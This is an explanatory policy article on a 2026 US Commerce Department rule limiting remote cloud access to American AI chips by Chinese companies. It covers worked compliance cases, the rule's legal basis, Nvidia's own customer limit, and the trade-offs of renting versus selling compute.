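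An online shop could qualify for the exception if it used the chips only to rank products for its customers. It would lose the exception if it also used them to write product descriptions, because systems that generate new content don't qualify. The operator would have to trust what the shop said about its use of the chips or monitor that use.

BIS can't switch off chips that are already in Malaysia, but it can refuse the operator new ones or put it on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Either measure would matter a great deal to a company planning to expand, but much less to one that already has all the GPUs it wants.

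#### A European reseller

A data centre in Frankfurt rents 2,000 B200s to a French company, which passes 400 of them on to the European subsidiary of a Chinese group. The data centre has no contract with the subsidiary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as applying beyond the direct customer, so the subsidiary's 400 GPUs still count. Their combined 14.4 million TPP crosses the threshold.

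The chip supplier will therefore want to know who the data centre's customers are, and the data centre will want to know who the French company's customers are. The French company may not want to give its customer list to a provider that could sell to those customers directly. It could ask an independent auditor to confirm that none of its customers is covered, but BIS hasn't promised to accept such confirmation. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract.

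The answer is less clear if the French company keeps all the GPUs and trains a model itself. According to Holland & Knight, the explanation published with the rule also covers customers that train models for covered companies or provide models to them. If the French company trains a model on commission for a Chinese bank, it is plainly covered. If it trains a model for general use and a Chinese bank buys a subscription, it is unclear whether all 2,000 GPUs count or only those that answer the bank's requests. It is also unclear whether publishing the weights would count as "providing" the model to every Chinese company that downloads it. On a broad reading, the rule could affect most European developers with Chinese users, which BIS may not have intended.

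### The authority BIS claims

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its legal argument depends on the rules for in-country transfers, which cover changes in how a foreign owner uses an American chip. BIS argues that renting the chip to a covered company is such a change. The argument is simpler for new chips, because BIS has long been able to attach conditions to an export based on what the buyer will do with it.

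The difficulty is with data centres that already have their chips, where WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be regulating a service it had told companies for years was outside its rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly give it power over remote access. Companies challenging the rule would certainly ask why the agency wanted Congress to grant a power it already had, and a court might ask the same. BIS could reply that it wanted to remove doubt, which is a common reason for legislation.

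More aggressively, the agency now maintains that the words "for an entity" have always covered a data centre whose main remote user is a covered company, and that companies which broke the 2023 rule on this reading should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments significant but contestable. A data centre operator that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions has a good argument that it had no fair warning. If it reports itself, it would be admitting to an offence when its conduct may have been legal.

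The Remote Access Security Act passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 and was still before the Senate in mid-November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to start again. The Act might also cover the American cloud in Virginia, since its stated aim is to restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to technology, wherever the chip is.

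A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let providers report suspicious customers voluntarily. This would help providers that want to report but worry about breaching a customer's confidence. It would do little to influence a provider that would rather keep a large customer. The November rule puts more pressure on such a provider because its own chip supplies are at risk.

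#### How specialists have responded

Most of the early analysis comes from law firms whose clients have to comply with the rule. The firms broadly agree on what it requires and worry most about the customer checks, the low threshold and the claims about past conduct. Katten considers the rule good news for data centres in allied countries because it doesn't ban American chips there.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, said in Stan's report that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If so, its effect may depend on who handles the applications, because officials deciding case by case can grant many licences or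 hardly any under the same text.

### Nvidia's own limit

In November, shortly before the government acted, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, Tom's Hardware reports. It would reportedly refuse to supply operators that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

The limit closely resembles the 50% test that BIS now finds in the 2023 rule, so Nvidia may have been protecting itself from the claim that it had sold chips "for" Chinese companies. The limit does little to restrict large operators. An operator with 100,000 B200s could rent 40,000 to Chinese companies and stay within the limit, although those chips together have 120 times the TPP that triggers the government's new control.

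An operator over the limit could also comply by buying more chips. If it rented 60,000 of its 100,000 GPUs to Chinese companies, it could get under the limit by adding about 22,500 GPUs for other customers. The Chinese companies would keep access to all 60,000 GPUs, and Nvidia would sell more chips.

Nvidia can still do some things that BIS can't. It often knows about a data centre before construction begins, and it can delay an order without giving public reasons or waiting for an appeal. Operators who depend on its next generation of chips will take its wishes seriously. But a chip maker's policy can change with its commercial interests, and an operator that Nvidia wrongly suspects has nowhere obvious to complain.

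### Which governments can set rules

A government can most easily regulate chips on its own territory. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins, then at the University of Oxford, carried out a census of the regions where the largest cloud providers offered GPUs and divided countries into three groups. The "Compute North" hosts chips suited to training advanced models, the "Compute South" hosts chips more useful for running them, and the "Compute Desert" has no public cloud GPUs.

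A country in the first group could require data centres to identify anyone training a large model. A country in the second group could regulate how companies run models locally, but developers would train them elsewhere. A country with no accelerators has to rely on rules for the companies that sell AI to its citizens. The census covers the big clouds' public regions but leaves out many of the independent data centres where Chinese companies rent chips, so some countries in South-East Asia probably have more influence than it suggests.

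Malaysia has begun to use that influence. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The government couldn't identify tenants from these figures, but it could notice if a site had imported 10,000 GPUs and was using only enough electricity for 2,000, which might mean that the rest had gone elsewhere.

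American rules limit how independently such a country can act, because it needs American chips. BIS has warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing. Even if Malaysia decided that renting to Chinese companies is legal, its data centres might be unable to buy the next generation of GPUs.

### Renting or selling to a rival

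If Chinese companies are going to use American chips at all, renting gives the United States more control than selling. If relations worsen, or a customer turns out to work for the military, the provider can cut off access the same day. A GPU already sold to China will keep working for years regardless of US policy. Renting also gives the provider usage records.

This control ends once the customer has the results it wanted. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 5,000 B200s for 90 days and runs them at 40% of their top speed. It can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a very large model, and download the model on the last day. Closing the account afterwards can only prevent later training runs. Renting is therefore much safer than selling if the worry is that the customer will suddenly change what it does, but only a little safer if the worry is what it will learn to build. Requiring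 the provider to detect training runs while they are under way would make renting safer, but the provider would again face all the difficulties of classifying workloads.

Critics argue that strict controls push customers to other suppliers. The move from buying chips in China to renting them in Malaysia suggests that Chinese companies look for the next available source. If the new rule closes that source, more of them will use chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, which gives those makers money and experience. American authorities would also no longer be able to trace these companies' work through a provider's records.

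The rule will probably cost American suppliers little at first. While accelerators are scarce, a Malaysian operator that loses a Chinese tenant can easily replace it, and Nvidia sells the same number of chips. The rule should also affect Chinese developers most during a shortage, because Chinese chip makers then have less spare capacity to offer them. As supply grows, operators will have empty racks and more reason to accept customers without asking who owns them, and Chinese developers will have better alternatives if they are refused.
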